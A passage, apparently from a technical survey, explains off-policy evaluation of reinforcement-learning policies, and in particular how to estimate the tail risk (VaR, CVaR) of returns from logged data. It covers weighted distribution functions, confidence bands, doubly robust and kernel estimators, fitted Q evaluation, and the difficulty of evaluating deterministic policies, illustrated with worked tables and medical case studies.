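These weighted returns have the right mean, but their tail is wrong because weighting changes the size of each return. A return of 8 with a weight of 2 becomes 16, which may be more than any episode can earn, and a good return with a small weight looks like a very bad one.

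### Reweighting the distribution function

To estimate the tail, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply the weight to the indicator that the return is at most t:

$$\hat F(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1\{G_i\le t\}$$

The indicator is 1 if Gᵢ ≤ t and 0 otherwise. For every t, F̂(t) is an unbiased estimate of F(t), the probability that the target policy's return is at most t. The method is called UnO, short for universal off-policy estimator, because F̂ can be used to estimate any property of the return distribution. The table shows the calculation for five logged returns.

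| Return | Weight | Weight divided by 5 | F̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The VaR at α = 0.20 is 4, the lowest return at which F̂ reaches 0.20. The worst 20% of outcomes is split equally between returns of 2 and 4, so the CVaR is 3. Without the weights, each return would have a probability of 0.20 and the CVaR would be 2. The target policy has the better tail because it is half as likely to produce the worst episode.

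The shortcut formula for continuous distributions fails here, as it did for policy A. It counts all the probability at or below the VaR, including the full 0.30 at a return of 4, and gives (0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 4)/0.20 = 7, which is higher than the VaR of 4. Chandak and colleagues give the correct version for discrete data in their appendix.

The probabilities in the table add up to 0.95, because weights average 1 only in the long run. There are three ways to handle the missing 0.05, and they give different tails. Suppose the lowest possible return is 0.

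| Method | Where the missing 0.05 goes | CVaR at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Count returns at or below t | Above the tail | 3.00 |
| Divide by the sum of the weights | Spread over all five returns | 2.95 |
| Count returns above t and subtract from 1 | At the lowest possible return | 2.00 |

Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias but usually reduces the variance. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the two ways of counting. The direct count has low variance where few returns lie at or below t, so it suits the lower tail of rewards. One sentence in the paper recommends counting from above for rewards, but the paper's variance formulas support the direct count. So does its experiment with costs, where the bad outcomes form the upper tail and counting from above was far more accurate.

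### One band for every risk measure

An estimate from five episodes, or even five thousand, needs a margin of error. F(κ) at any chosen return κ is the mean of the weighted indicators, so a confidence interval for a mean is also one for F(κ). UnO combines several such intervals into a band around the whole distribution function:

1. Set aside 5% of the log, and use it to choose some returns as key points and to divide the permitted failure probability δ among them.
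2. Use the rest of the log to calculate a confidence interval for F at each key point.
3. Extend each upper limit to all lower returns and each lower limit to all higher returns. This is valid because a distribution function never decreases.

The true distribution function lies inside the band everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ. In their experiments, Chandak and colleagues used about log n key points for n episodes. With more key points, the band would follow the curve more closely, but each interval would have to be wider.

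To get a lower bound on performance, the operator assumes the worst distribution that the band allows, which is the band's upper curve because it puts as much probability as possible on low returns. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, and the upper limits on F are 0.08 at a return of 2, 0.30 at 5 and 0.70 at 8. The worst distribution then has a probability of 0.08 at 0, 0.22 at 2, 0.40 at 5 and 0.30 at 8.

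| Measure | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Mean | 4.84 |
| VaR at 0.10 | 2 |
| CVaR at 0.10 | 0.4 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 0 |

All four bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ because they come from the same band. The bound on CVaR at 0.05 is uninformative because the band is consistent with 8% of episodes earning nothing. An operator who only needs the CVaR can choose the key points that give the highest CVaR bound on the held-out part of the log. These points are usually near the lower tail.

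Chandak and colleagues tested UnO on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a recommendation system and a grid world where the agent sees only part of the state. In most of these tests, the behaviour policy was an equal mixture of the target policy and random actions. They used up to about 95,000 episodes and repeated each test 30 times. UnO's bounds on the mean were about as tight as those of a method designed for the mean alone. Its bounds on the variance sometimes needed a tenth as much data as those of a specialised method. The bounds on CVaR tightened more slowly than those on the median.

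They also tried the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the log. The resulting intervals were much narrower, but their stated confidence level is only approximate.

### What the log has to contain

Importance sampling requires the probability that the behaviour policy would take each logged action. A recommendation system can record these probabilities, but doctors don't. Analysts can estimate them from the log, but then UnO's guarantee no longer holds. If the doctors also relied on information that the log omits, the estimate may stay wrong no matter how much data there is.

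When the behaviour policy's true action probabilities are available, hidden information does not bias the estimate, because the weights correct for how the policy chose its actions. This is an advantage over a posterior over models, which can put high probability on wrong models if the recorded states omit something important.

The behaviour policy must also have a reasonable chance of taking every action that the target policy might take. Estimation is harder when the target policy is deterministic, because an episode's weight falls to zero if even one logged action differs from the target policy's choice.

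Long episodes are a problem for any target policy because the weight is a product over steps. Suppose there are two actions, and the target policy takes one of them with probability 0.8 at every step while the behaviour policy takes each with probability 0.5. The average squared weight is 1.36 for one step and 1.36^T for T steps. Dividing the number of episodes by this average gives an effective sample size, which therefore shrinks exponentially as episodes get longer.

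| Steps | Average squared weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 7,350 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 460 |
| 20 | 469 | 21 |
| 50 | 4.8 million | 0.002 |

With 50 steps, a few episodes have very large weights and the rest barely count. If the log contains none of those few, the average weight is much less than 1. If the average is less than α, UnO uses the highest logged return as its estimate of the VaR, so the estimate can be highest when the data are least informative. The confidence bounds protect against this if the operator knows the lowest possible return.

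*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that nearly all work on confidence intervals for a policy's value assumes that the policy was known in advance. An operator with one log for both learning and evaluation can meet this condition by learning the policy on one part and evaluating it on another, which leaves less data for each.

The environment may also change after the log ends. If the operator can assume that F changes by at most ε at any return, Chandak and colleagues add ε to the upper curve. In the example with four bounds, an ε of 0.02 reduces the bound on CVaR at 0.10 from 0.4 to 0. For gradual changes, they extrapolate the trend in F from past episodes. They tested the extrapolation on 1,000 episodes from a recommendation system whose users' interests drifted. Bands that ignored the drift failed to contain the future distribution, while the extrapolated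 bands were wider and more accurate.

### From an error in the distribution to an error in risk

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar, independently developed approach for problems with one decision per episode. The paper calls a risk measure Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that an error of at most ε in the distribution function, at every return, changes the measure by at most Lε. If returns lie between 0 and D, L is D for the mean and D/α for CVaR. The same factor of 1/α appears for unweighted draws.

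VaR has no such constant because it can jump, as it did for policy A. An operator can still use a band to bound the VaR, but there is no general rule for how fast the bounds tighten.

To apply this, the operator needs a limit on ε. Huang and colleagues prove that, after capping F̂ at 1, the error is with probability at least 1 − δ no larger than

$$\varepsilon=w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

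where w_max is the largest possible weight. For returns between 0 and 1, estimating CVaR at 0.05 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1.4 million episodes even if every weight is 1. The DKW inequality for unweighted draws requires only 73,800. With a largest weight of 10, the formula requires 140 million. A second version of the bound depends mainly on the average squared weight. If that average is 2 and the largest weight is still 10, 2.9 million episodes are enough.

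The 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues extends the method to episodes with many steps and asks whether a better estimator could avoid these costs. In the notation used here, it states that for a large enough log, every estimator of CVaR has a worst-case average error of at least

$$c\,\frac{D}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E_\beta[w^2]}{n}}$$

where c is a fixed constant. Apart from constants, this matches the error of importance sampling. No cleverer use of the same log can therefore remove the dependence on the average squared weight in every environment.

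The factor 1/α is less well supported. If every weight is 1, the sharper bounds for unweighted draws give an error proportional to 1/√(αn), which is smaller than this lower bound when α is small enough. The proof also uses an inequality that fails for tails smaller than about 15%. A factor of 1/α is still realistic if the worst episodes have the heaviest weights, for example because the behaviour policy rarely took the actions that lead to them.

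### Adding a model to reduce the variance

The title question excludes a model, but a rough one can help without being trusted. The doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses the weighted data to correct it. For one decision in a situation xᵢ, with logged action Aᵢ, it is

$$\hat F_{\mathrm{DR}}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\bar F(t\mid x_i,\pi)+w_i\big(\mathbf 1\{G_i\le t\}-\bar F(t\mid x_i,A_i)\big)\Big]$$

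where F̄ is the model's probability of a return of at most t. If the action probabilities are correct, the correction removes any bias in the model on average. If the analyst has to estimate those probabilities, the estimator still converges to the truth when either they or the model are accurate, hence the name. The result can fall below 0 or decrease as t rises, so Huang and colleagues replace each value with the highest value so far and limit it to the range from 0 to 1.

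The model removes variance that comes from the behaviour policy's choice of action, but it cannot predict chance in the outcome, which limits its use in the tail. In the one-step problem with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, if 5% of returns are at or below t whichever action the policy takes, even a perfect model reduces the variance of the estimate at t by only about 1%. The reduction is 83% if 95% of returns are at or below t.

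A model can improve the tail estimate much more when there are many steps. If the first ten of 50 steps determine the return, a perfect model removes the variance caused by the other 40 weights. In the earlier example, the relevant average squared weight then falls from 4.8 million to about 22.

For one-step problems, Huang and colleagues turned two public classification datasets into decision problems by treating each class label as an action. The behaviour policy was 90% random, and they averaged results over 500 runs. On PageBlocks, the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as importance sampling for the same accuracy. On OptDigits, the model was poor at first, and the estimator did worse than importance sampling on small samples but better on samples larger than about 1,000. They measured accuracy by the largest error anywhere in the distribution function, and the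 only CVaR they report is at a level of 0.5, so the tenfold reduction in data may not apply to a 5% tail.

The 2022 experiments used episodes of up to 200 steps. In Cliffwalk, an agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid beside a cliff. The reward is −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and each step carries a 5% chance of being pushed towards the cliff. In a diabetes simulator, a controller chooses among six insulin doses and receives a reward of 1 for a healthy blood glucose level, −1 for a high one and −2 for a low one. In both environments, the doubly robust estimators were more accurate than all versions of importance sampling for both the mean and CVaR at 0.25. With very few episodes, the model alone was sometimes even more accurate.

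The proven guarantees do not yet reflect these results. The error bound for the doubly robust estimator is looser than the bound for importance sampling, and it grows with the largest one-step weight raised to the power of the number of steps. An operator who uses the estimator for its accuracy therefore has to rely on the bootstrap or accept a very wide guaranteed interval.

### Tighter bands and shorter weights

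Later work improves the confidence bounds or avoids multiplying weights over a whole episode. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) constructs a band for one-step problems that stays valid however often the analyst checks it as data arrive, and the analyst doesn't need to know the largest weight. In a simulation, the paper's intervals for the mean were also much tighter than those of the 2015 method that UnO applies at each key point, so replacing that method could tighten UnO's band.

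*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) also drops the assumption that observations are independent. If the environment changes, its band covers the average distribution so far. Each new return splits the interval between the two earlier returns on either side of it, and the band at a value t widens each time the interval containing t is split. For independent returns from a fixed continuous distribution, the number of these splits grows only logarithmically with the number of returns n, so the unweighted band still shrinks at a rate of √(ln n/n). The weighted band allows weights of any size, but large weights widen it because its width depends on the sum of their squares. An operator with a fixed log doesn't need the band to stay valid under repeated checks, which makes it wider, but can benefit from the weaker assumptions.

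Another group of methods learns the return distribution from single transitions, much as FQE learns the mean. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) develops this approach for logs from a policy other than the one being evaluated. The approach avoids the product of weights, but unlike UnO, it assumes that the recorded state contains everything that matters for the future. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) extends it to several kinds of reward at once, such as a treatment's benefit and its side effects.

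*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate all the quantiles of the return. It reports that this takes no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone. An estimate that is accurate over the whole distribution can still have a large error in a small tail, because the factor D/α multiplies any error in F.

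For one-step problems, *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (2025) combines weights and a model to estimate the outcome distribution in a form suited to complex outcomes. The software library *SCOPE-RL* (2023) can estimate the distribution function and its CVaR with a few lines of code.

### Confidence bounds and posterior percentiles

A lower confidence bound on the mean return serves much the same purpose in a decision as the VaR of the posterior value distribution. Both are low if the policy might be bad or if the log contains little information about it. A lower bound on the CVaR of returns is stricter, because it also guards against bad luck in a single episode. The table gives both kinds of bound for fast and slow, calculated from the counts in the log with exact binomial methods.

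| Quantity | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated CVaR of returns at 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 95% lower bound on that CVaR | 0 | 0 |
| 95% lower bound on the mean return | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| VaR at 0.05 of the value across models | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The estimated CVaR is higher for fast because importance sampling, like the best-fitting model, gives a failure rate of zero after four successes. The lower bound on the CVaR is 0 for both actions, since both logs are consistent with a failure rate above 5%. The bound on the mean is higher for slow, which is also the choice under the percentile criterion.

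For fast, the confidence bound is lower than the posterior VaR because the uniform prior adds an imaginary success as well as an imaginary failure. A prior with only the imaginary failure would make the two equal, at 0.47. UnO's bound could be at most about 0.26, because its calculation treats the number of times fast was tried as random instead of using the observed count of four.

The two guarantees also mean different things. Given this log and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true value is at least the posterior VaR at 0.05. A 95% confidence bound needs no prior, but its guarantee is about the procedure used to compute it. If the behaviour policy produced many logs of the same size, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be no higher than the true value.

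A posterior over models can also combine parts of different episodes. Suppose one group of patients received treatment X and then Y, and another received Z and then W. If both groups were in the same recorded state between treatments, a model can predict the result of X followed by W, which importance sampling cannot do because no logged episode contains that sequence. The prediction is correct only if the recorded state includes everything about the first treatment that affects the response to the second.

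## Why are deterministic policies hard to evaluate from logs?

Most solvers return a deterministic policy. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes Q-learning algorithms as always taking the action with the highest estimated value. Choosing at random could not raise the expected return, because the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Only some tail criteria favour randomness, as with the two policies like A whose mixture had the better CVaR.

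### One disagreement removes an episode

An episode's importance weight is a product with one factor per step, π(a|s)/β(a|s). If the target policy π is deterministic, the numerator is 1 when the logged action is the one π would take and 0 otherwise. The weight of the whole episode is therefore

$$w=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\prod_t\beta(A_t\mid S_t)} & \text{if every logged action agrees with }\pi\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

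A patient whose doctors followed π for 49 steps and departed from it at the 50th contributes nothing to the estimated mean or to UnO's distribution function. The table shows how quickly the number of usable episodes falls.

| Behaviour policy | Steps | Chance that an episode matches | Weight of a match | Expected matches in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 4 actions | 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 |
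| Takes π's action 90% of the time | 10 | 35% | 2.9 | 349 |
| Takes π's action 90% of the time | 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 5 |
| Takes π's action 99% of the time | 50 | 61% | 1.7 | 605 |

In the third row, the number of matches also varies from log to log. With three matches the weights average 0.58 instead of 1, and with eight they average 1.55. About one log in 175 has no matches.

Five matching episodes give almost no information about the worst 5% of outcomes, because there is a 77% chance that none of them comes from that tail. After normalisation each match has a probability of 0.20, so the estimated VaR and CVaR at 0.05 both equal the lowest of the five returns. If all five patients survive, the estimated tail contains no deaths, but a policy under which 45% of patients die would still produce five survivors one time in 20. The simplest VaR bound needs 59 matches, which takes about 11,400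 episodes here and about 62 million in the first row.

Determinism makes poor overlap worse but is harmless by itself. In the earlier example with two equally likely logged actions, a target policy that took one of them with probability 0.8 had an average squared weight of 1.36 per step. A deterministic target raises this to 2, which reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 ten-step episodes from about 460 to about 10. But the last row of the table describes a deterministic policy that is easy to evaluate. Li (2026) argues in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* that reliable evaluation depends on how often the behaviour policy takes the target's actions, not on how random the behaviour policy is overall.

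### Effective sample size in practice

For unequal weights, analysts usually calculate the effective sample size as

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Five equal weights give an effective sample size (ESS) of 5, but if one weight dominates, the ESS is close to 1. In a one-step problem with a deterministic target policy, the ESS of a large log is its size divided by E[1/q], where q is the probability that the behaviour policy takes the target policy's action for a given person. Suppose q is 0.9 for half the people and 0.02 for the rest. The logged action then matches the target policy's action 46% of the time, but the ESS is only 4% of the log's size, because the few matches in the second group each have a weight of 50.

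In hospital data, few patients' recorded treatment matches a deterministic policy throughout. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* describes a test set of 3,855 sepsis patients, of whom only 25 on average had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Even the deterministic policy closest to the doctors', which takes their most common action in every state, matched only 167 patients.

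These 25 patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals against 13 for the whole group, because a short stay gives the doctors and the policy fewer chances to disagree. In a large enough log, rare matches with long stays would have large weights and correct the imbalance, but a log of this size may contain none. The same problem made a policy of never treating anyone look better than all the others, because the only patients who matched it were those whose doctors had seen no need for fluids or vasopressors.

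The length of a time step also affects the chance that a policy matches every action in a record. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on records of up to 80 hours. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. If agreement stayed at 90% per step, the chance of a full match would fall from 12% with four-hour steps to 0.02% with one-hour steps.

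The ESS can be very small even when episodes are short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied the choice of anti-clotting drugs for 44,894 stroke patients, with six treatments and two decisions per patient. The ESS was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an ESS of 1.9 on 500 held-out patients for a policy that uses a language model, despite a cap on each step's ratio that affected 47% of the steps. A policy that chose treatments at random had an ESS of 1.0, with one patient carrying 99% of the weight, so making the target policy random does not solve the problem if it still differs greatly from the doctors' policy.

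A low ESS is a useful sign that a log will give inaccurate estimates, but ESS is a poor guide to which target policy's estimate to trust. Li tested this on simulated logs for one-step problems, such as deding which customers receive an offer. Across different behaviour policies, lower ESS went with larger errors. But when Li compared different target policies on the same log, the median rank correlation between ESS and error was only −0.11, where −1 would mean that a lower ESS always went with a larger error.

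Li's results also depended on knowing the behaviour policy's action probabilities. With exact probabilities, importance sampling had a bias of more than 10% in 6.3% of cases. With estimated probabilities, this rose to 37% to 63% of cases. The ESS became misleading when the estimated probability of treatment was the same for everyone. It was highest where the errors were largest, because the calculation no longer accounted for how rare some matches were. Li's simulated behaviour policies were hard to estimate, so these failure rates are for a difficult case.

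### Continuous doses and the kernel remedy

If actions are continuous, such as a dose in millilitres or the torque on a robot's joint, no logged action will exactly match the one a deterministic policy would choose. For example, if the target policy would give 0.5 ml, a behaviour policy that draws doses from a smooth density has zero probability of choosing exactly that dose. The density ratio between the two policies does not exist, because the target policy puts all its probability on a single dose and so has no density. In practice, every logged dose differs at least slightly from 0.5 ml and gets a weight of zero.

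The usual remedy gives credit for near misses. Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies*, start from an earlier one-step estimator that replaces the single dose with a narrow bump around it:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{K_h\big(A_i-\tau(S_i)\big)}{\beta(A_i\mid S_i)}\,R_i,\qquad K_h(u)=\frac1h\,k\!\left(\frac uh\right)$$

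Here τ(s) is the target policy's action in state s, k is a kernel (a symmetric curve with an area of 1), and the bandwidth h sets its width. A wide kernel uses more of the log but averages in the results of doses that the policy would never give. For small h and large n, the errors are approximately

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{h^2}{2}M_2\,\mathbb E\big[q''(S,\tau(S))\big],\qquad \text{variance}\approx\frac{\Omega}{nh}\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\mathbb E[R^2\mid S,\tau(S)]}{\beta(\tau(S)\mid S)}\right]$$

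where q″ is the curvature of the expected reward as the dose changes, and M₂ and Ω are constants of the kernel.

Suppose the logged doses are uniform between 0 and 1, and a dose a succeeds with probability 1 − 4(a − 0.5)². The target dose is 0.5, so its true value is 1. With 1,000 records and a flat kernel that accepts any dose within h of the target, the errors are as follows.

| h | Records used | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
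|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | −0.0001 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| 0.05 | 10% | −0.003 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.15 | 30% | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.057 |
| 0.40 | 80% | −0.213 | 0.019 | 0.214 |

With the best bandwidth, which shrinks as n^(−1/5), the mean squared error falls as n^(−4/5), compared with 1/n for ordinary importance sampling. Halving the typical error therefore takes 5.7 times as much data instead of 4 times. Kallus and Uehara's doubly robust version reduces the variance but does not improve this rate.

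Over many steps, a product of kernel weights has the same problem as a product of ordinary weights. The mean squared error falls only as n^(−4/(H+4)) for H steps. With 20 steps, halving the typical error would take 4,096 times as much data. Kallus and Uehara avoid this by replacing the product of past weights with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies reach a given state at a given step. This restores the rate of n^(−4/5), but the recorded state must contain everything that matters for the future, and the analyst has to estimate the ratio. Their only experiments, on a simple simulated task with 20 steps, measured how accurately the method estimates the direction in which to improve a policy. One version of the single-ratio approach was far more accurate than the alternatives, while another was slightly less accurate than the product version.

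These results concern the mean. An analyst could multiply UnO's indicator by the same kernel weight, but the resulting tail estimate would describe a policy that picks doses at random near the target policy's dose. If slightly higher doses were toxic, the estimate would include toxic reactions that the deterministic policy never causes.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) does without weights. It learns q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the target policy from then on:

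1. Set q to zero everywhere.
2. For each logged transition from s to s′ with action a and reward r, compute the target number y = r + γq(s′, π(s′)).
3. Fit a regression that predicts y from s and a, and use it as the new q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q hardly changes, then average q(s, π(s)) over the starting states.

FQE uses the target policy only to look up q(s′, π(s′)), so an episode need not match the policy from beginning to end. In the example with 50 steps and 90% agreement, importance sampling uses 5 of the 1,000 episodes, whereas FQE can use all 50,000 transitions, about 45,000 of which contain the target policy's action. A tiny ESS therefore does not by itself discredit an FQE estimate.

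The look-up may involve an action that the log does not contain near s′, but the regression still returns a number. If patients on doses of 0, 1 and 2 survived at rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, a straight line predicts that everyone survives on a dose of 4, whatever the dose's real effect. The next round of regression is then fitted to this prediction as if it were data, which passes any error back to earlier states.

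The repeated regression may also never converge. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* reports that FQE often diverges on policies from conservative Q-learning, a common offline algorithm. Results on FQE's accuracy vary widely. Rhee cites a 2021 study in which FQE's ranking of policies correlated at 0.89 with the true ranking, while Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.12 and 0.02 on two Atari games.

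Rhee's results show a different kind of failure, in which FQE's estimate of the treatment effect apparently included differences in how ill the patients were. Rhee used FQE because the weights were unusable, and the estimate showed a small improvement over the doctors (0.0069, p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration to the reward increased the estimated improvement to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But the main reward was the patient's disability after three months, and the patient's condition on arrival predicted most of that. After Rhee subtracted the predictable part from both rewards, the estimated improvement shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

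### Learning the shape of the kernel

*Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies* (Lee, Guntara and colleagues, 2024) combines FQE with a kernel so that the regression uses only the next action a′ recorded in the log. The kernel gives a transition more weight when a′ is close to the target policy's choice, and the method samples high-weight transitions more often when it updates q. Each update uses the weight of one action, so the method doesn't multiply weights along the episode.

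With d action dimensions, such as the joints of a robot, the bias again grows with h², but the variance grows with 1/(nhᵈ). In high dimensions the best bandwidth is wide and bias dominates the error. Lee and colleagues reduce the bias by adapting the kernel's shape to each state. They stretch it in directions where q hardly curves, since distant actions there add little bias, and narrow it in directions where q curves sharply. They calculate the shape from the second derivatives of the current estimate of q, and alternate between updating the shape, the bandwidth and q.

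They tested it on policies for simulated robots and on a pendulum task with an extra action that has no effect. The pendulum log contained half a million transitions, and each log for the first five robots contained a million. The table gives root mean squared errors in the estimated reward per step for some of the logs. "Mixed" and "replay" mean the same as in the RAMAC experiments.

| Log | FQE | Round kernel | Learned kernel |
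|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, one useless action | 8.126 | 0.250 | 0.115 |
| Hopper | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.637 | 2.549 | 2.080 |
| Walker | 241.319 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Ant | 3.219 | 2.255 | 1.800 |
| Humanoid | 8.860 | 0.293 | 0.246 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 0.080 | 0.457 | 0.418 |
| Walker, replay | 86.315 | 1.360 | 1.364 |

The learned kernel had a lower error than FQE on ten of the twelve logs, although the difference on one of them was well within the noise. FQE's enormous errors on Walker show how inaccurate repeated extrapolation can make its estimates. FQE did best on two HalfCheetah logs. Lee and colleagues suggest that in this task, where episodes never end early, the value may change slowly with the action, so extrapolation does little damage. The learned shape helped most when the behaviour policy was known, and made little difference on the replay logs, where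 they had to estimate that policy.

The method still needs logged actions close to the one the target policy would choose in every state that matters, and it estimates only the mean. Some later work does not cover deterministic target policies. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) finds that kernel weighting has an advantage in one-step problems when the estimated behaviour policy is slightly wrong, but it tests only random target policies and lists deterministic ones as future work. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* estimates whole return distributions, but for continuous actions it requires the target policy to have a density, which a deterministic policy lacks.

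### Stepwise weights and a little randomness

Another way to save data is to weight each reward only by the actions that came before it:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{k\le t}\frac{\pi(A_{i,k}\mid S_{i,k})}{\beta(A_{i,k}\mid S_{i,k})}\Big)R_{i,t}$$

With 90% agreement at each step, 59% of episodes still match after five steps and contribute their early rewards, although only 0.5% match to the end. Counting these early rewards helps with diabetes, where blood glucose gives a reward at every step, but not with sepsis, where the only reward is survival at the end.

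Stepwise weights also work only for the mean, which an analyst can estimate one step at a time because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The tail of the return depends on how rewards at different steps vary together. For example, if two rewards are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, their sum is 0 half the time if they are always equal, but always 1 if they are always opposite. Huang and colleagues note that stepwise formulas have no clear counterpart for the return distribution, which made it hard to extend doubly robust estimation of that distribution from one-step problems to longer episodes. For a deterministic target policy, their doubly robust estimator follows each logged episode until the first action the policy would not have taken, and uses the model's prediction from there on.

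In the sepsis data from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, none of these remedies settled whether the learned policy was better than the doctors. The unweighted estimators, including the doubly robust one, gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A learned model gave steady estimates, but it put the learned policy at around 70, which was impossible because a value of 50 already implied that no patient would die. A normalised doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy, but it inherited the model's overestimation, and the advantage disappeared in the version without a model.

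Analysts can also make the target policy slightly random. Sun and Tang replace the greedy action a* with

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf 1\{a=a^*\}+\varepsilon\,\hat\beta(a\mid s),\qquad \varepsilon=0.1$$

where β̂ is the estimated behaviour policy. A disagreement now multiplies the weight by 0.1 instead of 0. In the example with 50 steps and 90% agreement, every episode keeps some weight, but the ESS of 1,000 episodes rises only from 5 to 13. Setting ε to 0.5 would raise it to about 250.

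The estimate is then for the randomised policy rather than the greedy one. With ε = 0.1, the randomised policy departs from the greedy action at 1% of steps, so 39% of its episodes contain at least one departure. With ε = 0.5, 92% of episodes do. A few departures may hardly change the mean, but the worst 5% of episodes could all be among those that contain one. The problem disappears if the operator deploys the randomised policy. The same sepsis paper suggests showing doctors several recommended treatments and letting them choose, which would make evaluation easier and might be desirable anyway.

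| Method | What it needs in exchange | Covers the tail of returns? |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise weights | Rewards that arrive early, known action probabilities | No |
| Kernel weights | Logged actions near the target's, values that change smoothly with the action | Not in the published theory |
| FQE | A sufficient recorded state, reliable extrapolation by the regression | No, but distributional versions do |
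| Learned transition model | A sufficient recorded state, accurate transitions for the chosen actions | Yes |
| Slightly random target | Acceptance of an estimate for a different policy | Yes, for the randomised policy |

### When the behaviour policy is deterministic

When the target policy is deterministic, the estimate of its value is noisy, but a larger log reduces the noise as long as the behaviour policy sometimes takes the target's actions. If the behaviour policy is also deterministic, it takes only one action in each state, so even a very large log has no data on the other actions. A fixed scoring rule, such as the one behind the US military's security assessments in the Vietnam War, produces this kind of log. A target policy that always agrees with the rule is easy to evaluate because every importance weight is 1, but evaluating any other target policy requires extrapolation.

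Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, give an example from online recommendation. The logged system always shows the same ranking of three items, while the new policy would show that ranking 10% of the time and five others otherwise. The logged ranking has an importance weight of 0.1, but the other five have no defined weight because computing it would mean dividing by zero. Importance sampling in effect counts their reward as zero. If all six rankings earned the same reward, the estimate would be a tenth of the true value, no matter how much data was logged.

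Missing support makes a policy look poor on average but safe in its worst cases. UnO's distribution function would reach only 0.1, and the direct count places the missing 0.9 of probability above the tail. The estimated VaR at 0.05 would then be the median return of the logged ranking.

Tanaka and colleagues avoid the problem by using randomness in users' clicks instead of randomness in the system's rankings. A user may click on any item in a fixed ranking. If 20% of users click on an item under the logged ranking and 48% would click on it under the new policy, the estimator weights each reward from a click on it by 0.48/0.20 = 2.4. The estimate is unbiased if users have some chance of clicking on every relevant item and if what they do after a click doesn't depend on the other items shown. The analyst also has to estimate the click probabilities. Hospitals have no equivalent source of randomness,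 because a patient cannot receive by chance a drug that the doctor did not prescribe.

*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) instead uses data from other domains, which helps only if outcomes there also apply to the target domain. Analysts can also drop the people for whom the log has no relevant data. *DOLCE* (2025) argues that this changes the population under study and may exclude the people the new policy is meant to help.

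An organisation that can still decide how to collect data has better options. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing actions uniformly at random gives the best worst-case error if nothing is known about the future target policy or the rewards. But the error can still be very large, as in the case of one match in a million, and users or patients suffer the effects of the bad actions. If the organisation has even a rough idea of the rewards beforehand, a different logging policy is better.

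### Evaluating deterministic candidates with a posterior

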